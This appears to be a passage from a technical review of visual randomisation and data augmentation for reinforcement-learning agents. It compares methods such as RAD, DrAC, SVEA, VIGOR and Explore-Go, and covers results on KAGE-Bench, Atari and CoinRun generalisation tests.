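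Entrants in the 2019 MineRL competition received several versions of the game with different textures and shaders (small programs that control lighting and surface effects), along with demonstrations in the style of each version. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows one game state in three textures, including the original and one for validation. *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) kept the same design.

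When the demonstrations match the game, an entry can be retrained from scratch in a new visual style. Retraining would reveal whether a program relies on hand-written rules about the colour of wood or stone. It is a milder test of the agent than an unseen theme in Obstacle Tower, though, because the retrained policy practises in the new style before it is scored.

### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

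If training covers only a narrow range of looks, the target may fall outside it. Three themes are far fewer than the 1,000 combinations of textures and lighting that the object detector needed. In Cherepanov and colleagues' platformer, training on varied colours also worked better than training on a single colour.

A randomisation range can also fail to cover the target because it leaves out the parameter that changes. *VLK* (2026) tested a simulated humanoid robot that uses a camera to walk, in a laboratory scene with random lighting and camera positions. Without visual randomisation in training, the robot succeeded 41% of the time. Randomising only the camera raised this to 48%, randomising only the lighting raised it to 87%, and randomising both raised it to 90%. Visual randomisation evidently still matters for recent robot policies, but most of the benefit here came from lighting. The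 test varied the same two parameters as training, so it does not show how the robot would cope with new wall textures.

Varying everything as widely as possible can make the game too hard to learn. Slaoui and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart while the background colour varied across either an eighth or half of all possible colours. Agents trained on the smaller range learned more slowly than agents that saw only a white background. Those trained on the larger range also ended up with lower scores, and their scores differed greatly from one colour to another.

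In a car-racing game where part of the background could take any colour, PPO agents trained with ordinary randomisation failed to learn. So did a variant that concentrated on the colours with below-average scores, which should counter the weakness of the average objective. All agents had the same amount of training, so more time might have helped. Slaoui and colleagues did not try gradually widening the range of colours, the remedy that the Rubik's cube experiments suggest.

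Their solution was to let the agent play in only one style and use the random colours in a penalty much like Lee and colleagues' feature-matching loss. Lee and colleagues' agent also chose its actions from altered frames, whereas this one learns to play from frames in a consistent style and separately learns to ignore the background. The drawback is that the engine has to draw every state twice.

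With the penalty, agents learned the pole task about as fast as agents that saw only white, whatever the range of background colours. They also learned the car-racing game and drove well against a wide range of backgrounds. In the pole task, their estimates of future reward for a given state varied less across backgrounds. The standard deviation was 3.7, compared with 6.2 under ordinary randomisation and 10.1 with no randomisation. These results are encouraging, but both games were simple and only a background colour changed, so they do not show that the penalty would work in a game like Obstacle Tower.

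Agents trained with the penalty still needed a suitable range of training colours. Slaoui and colleagues took agents trained on the larger range and tested them on backgrounds from white through grey to black. The darker half had never appeared in training, and both the penalised agents and the ordinarily randomised ones did poorly on these unseen colours.

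## How altered frames enter the learning algorithm

Lee and colleagues' agent played on altered frames, while Slaoui and colleagues used them only to calculate a penalty. A third method is to let the agent play on ordinary frames and alter the recorded frames afterwards. This is the easiest to program, but it can violate the assumptions that learning algorithms make about where their data came from.

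### Training on altered frames directly

*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple method, RAD, which alters the frames in a batch of recorded play and passes them to the learning algorithm as if they were the originals. Nothing else changes, so RAD works both with PPO and with algorithms that learn from a store of old experience, such as SAC.

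RAD raised SAC's scores about fourfold on six simulated control tasks, but colour changes contributed little. In the task where Laskin and colleagues compared alterations, random crops and small shifts helped most. The agents trained and tested in the same surroundings, so the gain came from faster learning and doesn't show that they could handle new surroundings.

With PPO, the direct method has a fault. PPO tracks how far the policy has moved in each round of updates with the ratio

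ratio = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)

At the start of a round the two policies are the same, so the ratio should be 1. Suppose the agent jumped at a pit, and the old policy gave jumping a probability of 0.6 on the clean frame. The program then recolours the frame, and the same network gives jumping a probability of 0.2. The ratio is now 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33, far outside the usual band of 0.8 to 1.2, before the network has been updated.

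The effect depends on whether the jump turned out better or worse than expected. PPO measures this difference as the advantage, A. It multiplies A separately by the ratio and by the ratio clipped to the band, then maximises the smaller of the two products.

If A is +1, the products are 0.33 and 0.8. PPO uses the smaller, 0.33, and still makes jumping more likely, but with a third of the usual weight. It can continue until the ratio reaches 1.2, so the rule meant to keep each round's changes small allows the probability of jumping on the altered frame to rise from 0.2 to 0.72.

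If A is −1, the products are −0.33 and −0.8. PPO uses the lower value, −0.8, which is a constant, so the policy learns nothing from this bad action. If the probabilities are reversed, with 0.2 on the clean frame and 0.6 on the altered one, the ratio is 3. A good action then has no effect, and a bad one has three times the usual weight.

Raileanu and colleagues, who pointed out this fault, also reject using the altered frame in both halves of the ratio. The ratio would then start at 1, but the agent chose its action after seeing the clean frame, where it jumped with probability 0.6. The formula would use 0.2, the probability given the altered frame, so jumps would count three times as much as they should.

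The error in PPO's ratio disappears if the agent sees the altered frames while it plays, as it does with Lee and colleagues' filters or with a colour permutation fixed for each episode. A program can easily recolour each frame before the agent receives it, although Raileanu and colleagues argue that an agent can interact with a game only through the true frames. When the agent plays on altered frames, PPO must learn from exactly those frames, because the ratio will be wrong again if the program picks new colours before each pass over the recording.

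The effect of a faulty ratio depends on how strongly the alteration changes the network's output. In the Procgen games Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, RAD did worse than plain PPO when it used greyscale or random convolution. But RAD beat plain PPO on average when it used the best transformation for each game, so a faulty ratio does not always ruin training.

### Clean frames for PPO, altered frames for a penalty

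Raileanu and colleagues' own remedy is data-regularised actor-critic, or DrAC. It computes the whole PPO objective, J_PPO, on clean frames and uses the altered frames only in two penalties:

J_DrAC = J_PPO − α · (G_π + G_V)

G_π = KL[ π(· | o) ‖ π(· | f(o, ν)) ]

G_V = ( V(o) − V(f(o, ν)) )²

The clean frame is o, and f(o, ν) is the same frame after a transformation with random settings ν. G_π measures how much the action probabilities differ between the two frames, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. G_V is the squared difference between the forecasts of future reward for the two frames. The weight α is 0.1, the best of six values tried.

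Suppose there are only two actions, jumping and waiting. The clean frame gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the altered frame 0.2 and 0.8. Then

G_π = 0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.2) + 0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.8) ≈ 0.38

If the value estimates are 5.0 and 4.5, G_V is 0.25 and the total penalty is 0.1 × 0.63, or about 0.06. If the altered frame had given action probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, G_π would have been only 0.02.

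DrAC treats the outputs for the clean frame as fixed and adjusts only those for the altered frame, which Raileanu and colleagues found more stable. Like Lee and colleagues' feature matching, DrAC's penalties encourage only consistency, so the agent still has to learn good play from the PPO objective. Unlike feature matching, DrAC compares only the final outputs, so the network can represent the two frames differently as long as those outputs match. Removing either penalty lowered the average score on held-out levels, and removing the one on action probabilities lowered it more.

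Different games favour different transformations, and trying all eight candidates separately would take eight training runs per game. A version called UCB-DrAC searches during a single run. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler deciding which of several slot machines to play. Before each update, it picks the transformation f with the highest value of

Q(f) + c · √( ln t / N(f) )

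Q(f) is the agent's average score after the last ten updates that used transformation f, N(f) counts how often the program has chosen f, and t counts all updates so far. The square root favours transformations the program has rarely tried, and c, set to 0.1, controls how strongly.

Suppose that after 100 updates, the program has used jitter 60 times, with an average score of 7.00, and crops 5 times, with an average of 6.95. Jitter gets 7.00 + 0.03 = 7.03 and crops get 6.95 + 0.10 = 7.05, so the program tries crops next. The program averages only recent scores because the agent keeps improving, and an average over the whole run would include scores from when the agent could barely play.

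In Dodgeball, the bandit settled on crops early. In Ninja, the transformations had similar effects at first, and the bandit took 15 million of the 25 million training steps to settle on jitter. The bandit chooses using only scores from training levels, so it could favour a transformation that helps only on those levels. But it did about as well on held-out levels as using each game's best transformation throughout, even though Raileanu and colleagues had identified those transformations from test results. Picking a transformation at random for each update did little better than plain PPO.

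Nafi and Hsu, in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmentation Invariant Representation*, also keep altered frames out of PPO but train the encoder on them in a separate step. This step reduces 1 − cos(z, z′), where z and z′ are the encoder's output vectors for the clean and altered frames and cos(z, z′) is the cosine of the angle between z and z′. The loss doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so (2, 5) and (4, 10) give a loss of zero.

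The encoder step comes before the PPO step so that the encoder doesn't change just after the policy has adapted to it. Nafi and Hsu also found that combining everything into one loss often made training unstable. They decided against contrastive learning, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes all other pairs apart, because two frames that look very different may call for the same action. Their graphs show better results than DrAC, but cover only four Procgen games for crops and two each for greyscale and colour jitter, with five runs per game.

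### Value-based learning and clean targets

Deep Q-learning has no ratio to go wrong, but it has a problem of its own. It learns a Q-value for each action, which is the future reward to expect after taking it, by moving each estimate towards a target:

target = reward + γ · (highest Q-value in the next frame)

The discount γ, often 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. A slowly updated copy of the network supplies the Q-value for the next frame, so the targets depend on the network's own estimates.

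Suppose the reward is 0 and the copy estimates the next frame's value at 8.0 when the frame is clean, 6.0 under one random filter and 10.0 under another. The target is then 7.92, 5.94 or 9.90, depending on a filter that has nothing to do with the game. These errors might average out, but each estimate also feeds into later targets, so the errors can spread and sometimes prevent learning.

*Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* identifies these noisy targets as one of two causes of instability. The other is training only on altered frames. When the network cannot fit them well, their errors dominate the updates and spoil its estimates for clean frames too. The paper's method, SVEA, deals with both problems as follows:

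1. The agent plays on clean frames and stores its experience.
2. The program draws a batch from the store and computes every target from the clean next frame.
3. It makes an altered copy of each current frame and moves the Q-values of both versions towards the same target.
4. If the agent has a separate policy network, the program trains it on clean frames only.

The loss for one action is

L = ½ · (Q(o, a) − target)² + ½ · (Q(f(o), a) − target)²

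With a target of 7.92 and estimates of 7.5 on the clean frame and 6.0 on the altered one, the two terms are 0.09 and 1.84. Nearly all of the correction therefore goes to the altered frame, where the estimate is worse. The policy network never trains on altered frames, but it uses the same encoder as the Q-values and so benefits indirectly. (In the experiments, even the "clean" frames had small random shifts.)

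The comparison method, DrQ, applies the alteration to both the current and the next frame. Across six alterations and five control tasks, SVEA learned faster than DrQ in 27 of 30 cases. DrQ can reduce the noise by averaging over several altered copies, but with averaging it took about six times as long to match SVEA.

In one test, agents learned to control a simulated robot arm in one fixed scene and were then tested in 25 others with new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. The table gives average success rates over five runs with a convolutional network.

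| Training method | Reaching, training scene | Reaching, new scenes | Pushing, training scene | Pushing, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ with small shifts only | 100% | 60% | 76% | 26% |
| DrQ with random convolution | 59% | 77% | 13% | 12% |
| SVEA with random convolution | 100% | 89% | 72% | 48% |

In the reaching task, the direct method made the agent worse in training but better in new scenes, so it taught some invariance. In the harder pushing task, the agent hardly learned to push with the same method. SVEA kept nearly all the training performance in both tasks and did best in new scenes, although pushing still failed there about half the time.

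More recent methods are similar. *DeGuV* (Pham, Chi and colleagues, 2025) uses SVEA's two-part loss for a robot arm and adds a mask that hides irrelevant pixels. It computes the mask from a depth camera's readings, because colour changes do not affect them. Wang and colleagues give the altered frame to the encoder being trained and the clean frame to a slowly changing copy, which supplies the target.

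### Agents that learn a model of the game

Some agents also learn a dynamics model, which takes the encoded current frame and an action and predicts the encoding of the next frame. The agent can then try out sequences of actions inside the model before it acts.

Park and colleagues argue that unfamiliar scenery harms agents with a model more than agents without one, because the model's errors compound. A strange background distorts the encoding of the first frame, and each prediction builds on the one before. If every step multiplied the error by 1.5, for instance, an error of 0.1 would grow to 0.34 after three steps. An agent without a model doesn't chain predictions together in this way.

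Their method, VIGOR, trains the model on short recorded segments of play. Half of the segments in each batch start from a frame with only a small random shift, and the other half start from a frame with a shift and a photographic overlay. The model predicts forward from this first frame using the recorded actions, and VIGOR compares each prediction with the real later frame:

loss = ‖ predicted encoding − encoding of the real later frame ‖²

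The later frames have small shifts but no overlay, and their encodings serve as fixed targets in the updates. The model can therefore match them only by removing the overlay's influence from its predictions. As in SVEA, the input is a strongly altered frame and the target comes from a nearly clean one.

VIGOR also compares the encodings of the same frame with and without the overlay, after scaling both to length 1. The squared distance between them is 2 − 2 · cos(z, z′), which is twice Nafi and Hsu's loss. The comparison keeps the encoder stable, which matters because the dynamics model, the value estimates and the planner all depend on it.

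On six control tasks with unfamiliar visuals, VIGOR averaged 778, compared with 599 for the same kind of agent without these additions and 726 for SVEA. On four robot-arm tasks, it averaged 132, compared with 40 and 83 respectively. The additions clearly help agents of this type, but the best agent without a model scored 752 on the control tasks, so VIGOR's lead there is only about 3%. None of these tasks is a game, and a model of a game with many small enemies and bullets may be harder to protect with these additions.

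### How often to redraw the change

All of these methods need a schedule for drawing new random settings. Laskin and colleagues draw different settings for different items in a batch but use the same settings throughout a stack of consecutive frames. With PPO, they also keep the settings the same over time.

| New settings for every | Suitable for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Agents that see one frame and have no memory | Changes of colour can look like movement |
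| Frame stack | Agents with no memory beyond the stack | An agent with memory cannot rely on colours it saw earlier |
| Episode or video segment | Agents with memory | Each update covers fewer looks, and each look comes with few levels |
| Batch | Agents of any kind, if the batch holds whole episodes | Each update favours a single look |

In each round, Raileanu and colleagues' Procgen set-up runs 64 copies of a game for 256 steps, producing 16,384 frames. Their agents see one frame at a time and have no memory, so DrAC can safely draw new settings for every frame, and again on each of its three passes over the data. If it drew settings once per episode, a round might contain little more than 64 different sets of settings.

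Each of those looks would also belong to a single level, so during one round the value function could use the colours to identify the level and predict the reward. That link would not hold in the next round, so the harm is probably small.

Lee and colleagues avoid this link by using one filter for all 32 copies of the game, so every level in the round has the same colouring. But the whole update then depends on that filter and may improve play under it at the expense of others. The practical effect of these problems is less clear than the danger of recolouring frames within a stack.

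### Learning from gameplay video

Agents that imitate human players avoid both the ratio problem and the noisy targets. In behavioural cloning, the network receives a frame from a recording and learns to predict the button the player pressed. The target is the recorded button, so altering the frame does not change it. The only remaining risk is that this button no longer suits the altered frame.

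After most colour changes, the recorded action is still correct. A player who jumped over a brown pit would presumably have jumped over a purple one. Mirroring can make the action wrong, because if the player moved right towards a coin, the mirrored frame shows the coin on the left. The program could swap left and right in the recorded actions, but any text on the screen would still be backwards.

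Raileanu and colleagues note the same problem with mirrored frames in reinforcement learning. But mirroring was the best of their eight transformations in the Procgen game BossFight, so an alteration that breaks the rule is not always harmful.

OpenAI used colour changes when it trained a Minecraft agent on web videos. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) first paid people to play while a program recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train a network to infer the player's actions from the video. That network then labelled about 70,000 hours of web video, and the agent learned to imitate the labelled actions.

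The labelling network was trained on frames whose saturation, brightness and contrast were changed by up to 20% and whose hue was shifted by up to a fifth of the colour wheel, enough to turn pure red into yellow-green. The frames were also rotated and sheared by up to 2 degrees, rescaled by up to 2% and shifted by up to 2 pixels. The paper does not list mirroring among the changes, and it describes the agent's own training as similar. The small geometric changes hardly affect the labels, because the network predicts mouse movements relative to the current position, and a shift moves the cursor and its target together.

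The program drew these settings once for each segment of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play. The labelling network uses the picture's movement to work out how the player turned the camera, so a shift that changed from frame to frame would look like the camera shaking.

The brightness changes were plausibly needed, because the paid players' recordings used Minecraft's darkest setting, while many web videos are brighter. But Baker and colleagues, who compare other design choices, report no training run without the colour changes. They also tried to exclude videos with modified graphics, so the agent saw far less variety than a re-textured Minecraft would have provided.

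*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA network trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. Magne and colleagues randomly changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of frames, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and cropped them. The network predicts the next 16 actions from a single frame, so it doesn't need consistent colours across frames. They do not report a test without these image changes. Their relative gains of up to 52% on unfamiliar games come from comparing a pretrained network with one trained from scratch. The colour changes may have added little variety to data that already covered so many games.

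Magne and colleagues masked one misleading cue in their videos, an on-screen display of the player's controller with the pressed buttons lit up. They obtained the actions from this display, and an agent could learn to read it and ignore the game. Changing the colours would not prevent this, because a lit button stands out in any colour.

Visual randomisation probably mattered more for the separate network that reads the controllers shown in the videos. This network was trained on 8 million artificial frames that varied the controller's size and transparency and the video compression. On real recordings, it identified the state of the buttons correctly 96% of the time. The method is much like Tobin and colleagues' domain randomisation, with exact labels and a clear idea of what would vary in the real videos.

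### Extra states in place of extra colours

An agent can sometimes learn to ignore the background without any change to the pixels. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a cross-shaped world that has its goal in the centre. Each of four training levels has its own background colour and starts the agent at the end of a different arm. An agent that always heads straight for the goal sees only four situations, and it can tell the right move in each from the background colour.

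The agent can also travel from the end of one arm to the next. If it trains from all four ends in every level, it sees 16 situations, and each colour appears with all four correct moves. The colour then does not predict the right move, just as when a game randomises its backgrounds. Ordinary PPO agents learned all four levels but failed on a white background, while agents that trained on the extra situations could generalise to it.

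These extra states can make the agent's Q-values less accurate. In a maze of four rooms with 200 training levels, Weltevrede and colleagues added a small share of random moves to the experience of a deep Q-learning agent. Its training score hardly changed and its score on other levels rose slightly, but its Q-values became less accurate. The target for a random move depends on the Q-value of the action the agent would take next, and the agent may never have tried that action there. A recoloured frame avoids this problem if its target is computed from the original frame.

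The proposed remedy, Explore-Go, starts each training episode with an exploration phase of random length. The agent then continues from wherever it ends up and learns only from this second part, so it finds out what its own actions lead to in unusual places. Explore-Go had more accurate Q-values than the agent with random moves and did much better on new levels. Another method explored more of the maze throughout training, but its Q-values were less accurate and it generalised less well.

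This fits the idea that extra data helps more when its targets are accurate, though Weltevrede and colleagues say their results do not fully isolate the effect. Explore-Go also uses part of its playing time on steps it never learns from, but it still performed better when the comparison counted those steps. With PPO, it needs a second agent to explore.

Explore-Go also improved results when combined with RAD on control tasks, so extra states and altered frames can work together. Exploration cannot replace recolouring entirely, because it only reaches what the training levels contain. If every training level of a platform game is set in a forest, for example, more exploration will not show the agent the same pit in a desert.

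## Tests in which only the appearance changes

Lee and colleagues tested agents on one CoinRun level with 26 new backgrounds, changing nothing else. KAGE-Bench, a benchmark Cherepanov and colleagues built around their adjustable platformer, changes one visual property at a time, so it can also show which changes hurt agents' performance.

### One platformer in many looks

The character runs to the right over uneven ground. The agent sees a single frame of 128 by 128 pixels and can press left, right and jump in any combination. It earns reward for reaching new ground and loses reward for jumping, standing still and taking time. An episode lasts 500 steps. A perfect run covers about 500 pixels, and a run counts as a success if it covers at least 490.

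An agent fails if it hesitates for more than about ten steps, however well it plays the rest of the level. Success rates can therefore fall sharply even when the character still gets most of the way through the level.

For each of the 34 pairs, Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten PPO agents from different random starts for 25 million steps each, using only the first look. They tested the agents in both looks during training, so each drop in performance reflects a change in how the agent acts in the same underlying game states.

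The pairs fall into six groups: the character, the background, moving distractions, lighting effects, filters over the whole picture, and "layout". Despite its name, "layout" refers to the colour of the ground, not its position.

The table shows average success rates for ten of the pairs. The drop is relative, so a fall from 90% to 7% counts as (90 − 7) / 90, or 92.2%.

| Training look | Test look | Success, training look | Success, test look | Drop |
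|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black background | Purple | 90% | 7% | 92.2% |
| Black background | Purple, lime and indigo | 90% | 1% | 98.9% |
| Red, green and blue backgrounds | Purple, lime and indigo | 80% | 65% | 18.8% |
| One background image | Another image | 94% | 85% | 9.6% |
| Three background images | Another image | 77% | 78% | None |
| Normal colours | Hue shifted by 180 degrees | 86% | 1% | 98.8% |
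| Normal colours | Colour removed | 100% | 2% | 98.0% |
| Cyan ground | Red ground | 86% | 32% | 62.8% |
| Teal circle as character | Pink circle | 99% | 85% | 14.1% |
| Teal circle as character | Teal line | 70% | 49% | 30.0% |

Removing the colour leaves nearly every outline in place, yet success fell from 100% to 2%, so these agents didn't play by shape alone. The hue shift moves every colour to the opposite side of the colour wheel, turning cyan into red, for example. It hurt performance more than recolouring only the ground did, perhaps because it recolours the whole picture.

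Recolouring the character reduced performance far less, and changing its shape reduced performance more than changing its colour. Perhaps the agent hardly needs to search for the character, because the camera keeps it in a similar part of the screen.

Two colour changes can produce equally bad success rates but shorten runs by very different amounts. With the hue shift, the average run fell from 453 pixels to 347, about 70% of the required distance, so the agent was mostly playing too slowly or clumsily to reach a demanding target. With a purple background instead of black, the average fell to 183 pixels, and the agent could barely play.

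The average drop was 86.8% for filters, 80.5% for lighting, 53.3% for backgrounds, 30.9% for distractions and 21.1% for the character. These averages are weak evidence of how much a typical visual change would hurt performance, because Cherepanov and colleagues first tried many settings with the same kind of PPO agent and then chose pairs that ranged from harmless to severe.

### What varied backgrounds add

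Most of the pairs show only that an agent trained with one look does badly when that look changes. The second and third rows of the table give the benchmark's most direct evidence that randomising backgrounds helps, because the test backgrounds are the same and the training backgrounds differ. On three colours that neither group had seen, agents trained on black succeeded 1% of the time, and those trained on red, green and blue succeeded 65% of the time.

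The three-colour agents did this despite a lower success rate in training, which averaged 80% with a standard error of 13 points. We would expect that standard error if eight runs had learned the game perfectly and two had not learned it at all. If so, the eight successful agents averaged about 81% on the unseen colours.

However, the group that trained on three colours instead of one also trained on something other than black. Black may be unusually poor preparation, because black pixels normally enter a network as zeros and add nothing to a filter's output. Any coloured background then adds something new across the whole frame. KAGE-Bench has no pair in which agents train on a single colour other than black, such as red, so we can't tell how much of the 64-point difference comes from the variety of colours.

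The pairs with background images suggest that variety within an image also matters. Agents trained with one image lost only 9.6% on a different one. A single image can contain many colours and textures, and by default it scrolls as the character moves, so the agent sees the ground against a changing background even without randomisation.

Training with three images removed the remaining gap, but its effect on test scores is less clear. The three-image agents succeeded 78% of the time on the new image, compared with 85% for the one-image agents. The three-image average has a standard error of 13 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In a second version of the test, with a skeleton as the character, the three-image agents succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 89% for the one-image agents. Together, the two versions give modest evidence that training with more images helps.

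### Best checkpoints and a blind policy

For all of these scores, Cherepanov and colleagues tested each agent every 300 PPO updates, about five times during training, and kept the highest result for each appearance. The two scores in the same row may therefore come from different points in training, which would explain how agents could do slightly better on the new image than on their training images.

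This method raises the test scores, because someone who trained an agent on black backgrounds and then released it would not know which checkpoint played best on purple ones. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the method to find out how much transfer was possible, but the drops in score would probably be larger in ordinary use.

A policy that ignores the screen and always presses right and jump succeeds 59% of the time, only six percentage points less than the three-colour agents' 65%. Random button presses succeed 0% of the time.

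The three-colour agents averaged a return (total reward) of −341 on the unseen colours, while the blind policy averages about −5,000. By default, the game deducts 10 points for each step on which the agent presses jump, so pressing it for 500 steps loses 5,000 points. The three-colour agents must therefore have chosen much more carefully when to jump.

The agents trained on a black background succeeded 7% of the time on purple, far less often than the blind policy, which ignores the picture. The unfamiliar background made them choose the wrong actions, which fits Zelezetsky and colleagues' finding that new scenery can affect the policy head much as a change of position would.

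### Coloured cutout helped, but cropping prevented learning

Cherepanov and colleagues also tried several existing augmentation methods on eight of the hardest pairs. They trained PPO agents on frames with coloured cutout, as in RAD, and again ran each pair with ten random starts. The table gives success rates for six of the pairs when the appearance was unfamiliar.

| Change in the test look | Plain PPO | PPO with coloured cutout |
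|---|---|---|
| Seven moving shapes like the character | 6% | 34% |
| Four lights | 4% | 23% |
| Higher brightness | 4% | 16% |
| Strong light in the centre of the screen | 1% | 11% |
| Hue shifted by 180 degrees | 1% | 3% |
| Red ground instead of cyan | 32% | 4% |

The other two pairs replaced a black background with random noise or with purple. Cutout raised the average return from −1,979 to −304 on noise and from −1,489 to −261 on purple. It helped on seven of the eight pairs, though its effect on the hue shift was negligible. Even its best result in the table is far below the 100% that the same agents reached with the visuals they were trained on.

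The only clear loss came from recolouring the ground. Cutout agents see the cyan ground in every training frame, along with randomly coloured rectangles that have no effect on the game. They may learn to ignore anything in another colour, which would include a red floor. If so, an alteration that usually leaves an important object in its original colour can make the agent rely more on that colour.

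Cutout may not account for all of the improvement, because the cutout agents also ran on a different software implementation from the plain PPO agents. They reached 100% in training on all eight pairs, while plain PPO ranged from 60% to 95%, so some of the improvement may come from more reliable training. Choosing pairs on which plain PPO had done badly also gives any other method a slight advantage.

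Four other methods failed to learn the game, with success rates of about 1% even with the visuals used in training: PPO with random cropping and resizing, DrQ, SVEA, and CURL, which trains its encoder by contrastive learning. Cherepanov and colleagues attribute the failures to changes of position. A platform-game agent has to judge how far away a cliff is and when to jump, but cropping or shifting the image moves both the character and the cliff on the screen. Some crops removed the character.

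This explanation fits the cutout result, since cutout leaves everything in place and did not prevent learning. It is most convincing for PPO with cropping, which uses the same basic algorithm. DrQ, SVEA and CURL learn from stored experience, so something else about them might have caused their failure. The result doesn't show that recolouring fails with these algorithms, because the agents never became good enough to test it.

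KAGE-Bench's published comparisons include neither random convolution nor colour shuffling. Random convolution did much better than cutout in Lee and colleagues' CoinRun test, so the cutout results on KAGE-Bench probably understate what visual randomisation could achieve there. Cherepanov and colleagues warn that one simple platformer with artificial visual changes cannot give a general ranking of difficulty, and that other kinds of agent may fail on different changes.

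### Small changes to Breakout

The same fragility had already appeared in another game. Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained an agent on the Atari game Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The agent scored 302 points. They then drew extra shapes on the screen without changing how the ball, paddle or bricks behaved.

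The score fell to 3 with one added rectangle the size of a brick, to 2 with green lines in the background, and to 0 with diagonal lines or a square that occasionally moved. Training the old network further in the altered game took at least as long as training a new one. With the added rectangle, new networks reliably passed 300 points, while networks that started from the old one had difficulty passing 200.

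Gamrian and Goldberg's remedy was to train a second network to translate frames from the altered game back into the original look. The old agent played from the translated frames and scored between 300 and 362 in all four versions without further training.

The agent could evidently still play Breakout as long as the pictures looked familiar. But the method is less convenient than visual randomisation because the translator needs frames from each new look in advance. Gamrian and Goldberg also used scores from the altered game to choose which version of the translator to keep.

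### New colours and new rules in Atari games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a much wider set of Atari games, altered by overwriting values in each game's memory while it ran. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games only, and their average performance fell sharply on the altered ones.

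That average combines colour changes with changes to how the game behaves. Of the 32 alterations in the main comparison, five only recolour something. Most of the others alter the game's behaviour, for instance by stopping the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. An agent's failure on those doesn't show whether it can handle new colours.

The table separates the two kinds. It also includes PPO agents that receive binary masks, which show where the objects are but not their colours. The scores are averages of the middle half of the results, so very good and very bad episodes have little influence.

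| Game and alteration | Kind of change | PPO from pixels, original → altered | PPO from masks, original → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player turned red | Look | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turned red | Look | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 |
| Breakout, all bricks turned red | Look | 391 → 413 | 259 → 278 |
| River Raid, new colour scheme | Look | 16,186 → 368 | 7,958 → 7,850 |
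| Freeway, all cars turned black | Look | 31 → 25 | 33 → 33 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | Rules | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 |
| Kangaroo, all dangers removed | Rules | 13,525 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 |
| Pong, opponent still while the ball approaches the agent | Rules | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 |

The damage to the pixel agents' play depended on what changed colour. Red bricks did no harm in Breakout, but a red paddle and ball ruined the agent's play. In the recoloured version of River Raid, where the player flies a jet along a river, the agent scored a quarter of the 1,476 points that random play earns.

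The masks removed colour from the input, so the agents that used them lost almost nothing when the colours changed, but their scores still fell to zero under two of the three rule changes. Visual randomisation should have the same limit, because recolouring a game can't show an agent what to do when the traffic stops.

However, a separate step finds the objects before the agent receives any input, and that step still worked with the new colours, so the masks don't prove that a network can learn to ignore colour. The agents that used masks also trained for only 40 million frames, so their original scores can't be fairly compared with those of the pixel agents.

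Blüml and colleagues convert each frame to greyscale for the pixel-based PPO agents, so a new colour reaches the network only as a different shade of grey. The change in shade still ruined play in three of the five recoloured games. A red object might also blend into its surroundings in greyscale, which would make the altered game harder to see as well as unfamiliar.

People had no such trouble in the two recoloured games they tried. After about half an hour with the original, players' average scores rose with the new colours, from −2.8 to −0.9 in Boxing and from 8.4 to 10.3 in Breakout. The extra practice may explain these small improvements, and the players were far weaker than the agents to begin with.

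None of these Atari agents trained with visual randomisation, so their failures show why an agent might need it but not whether it works. The evidence that it works comes from comparisons such as KAGE-Bench's test of black backgrounds against varied ones.

### The same pattern in control tasks

Simulated control tasks show a similar but milder pattern. In Park and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar visuals, DrQ-v2, which alters its training frames only by shifting them slightly, averaged 626 out of 1,000 on the six control tasks, 100 points below SVEA. On the four robot-arm tasks it scored 41, about half as much as SVEA. The tests also change lighting and camera positions, and the two algorithms differ in more than how they alter frames, so these gaps are only rough evidence for recolouring. Wang and colleagues list more direct evidence for random convolution, which scored high when only the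 colours changed and much lower with video backgrounds.

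## Tests on levels with new layouts

In the standard CoinRun and Procgen tests, the held-out levels have new layouts, but their artwork comes from the same pool as that of the training levels. This leaves less for visual randomisation to correct than in a test with unfamiliar scenery. Training on more levels is also a simpler alternative.

### More CoinRun levels

In their CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited number of levels. Each agent played for 256 million timesteps, with five runs per setting. The table gives success rates for a small network with three convolutional layers and for IMPALA, a deeper network that became the usual choice for Procgen.

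| Training levels | Small network, held-out levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, held-out levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

With 100 training levels, the deeper network has no advantage on held-out levels, but with 500 it leads by almost ten percentage points. With 4,000, it does nearly as well on held-out levels as on the training levels. Each background already appears about 15 times in a set of 500 levels, so the rise in the network's held-out score from 80.3% with 500 levels to 95.9% with 4,000 probably comes more from new layouts than from new scenery.

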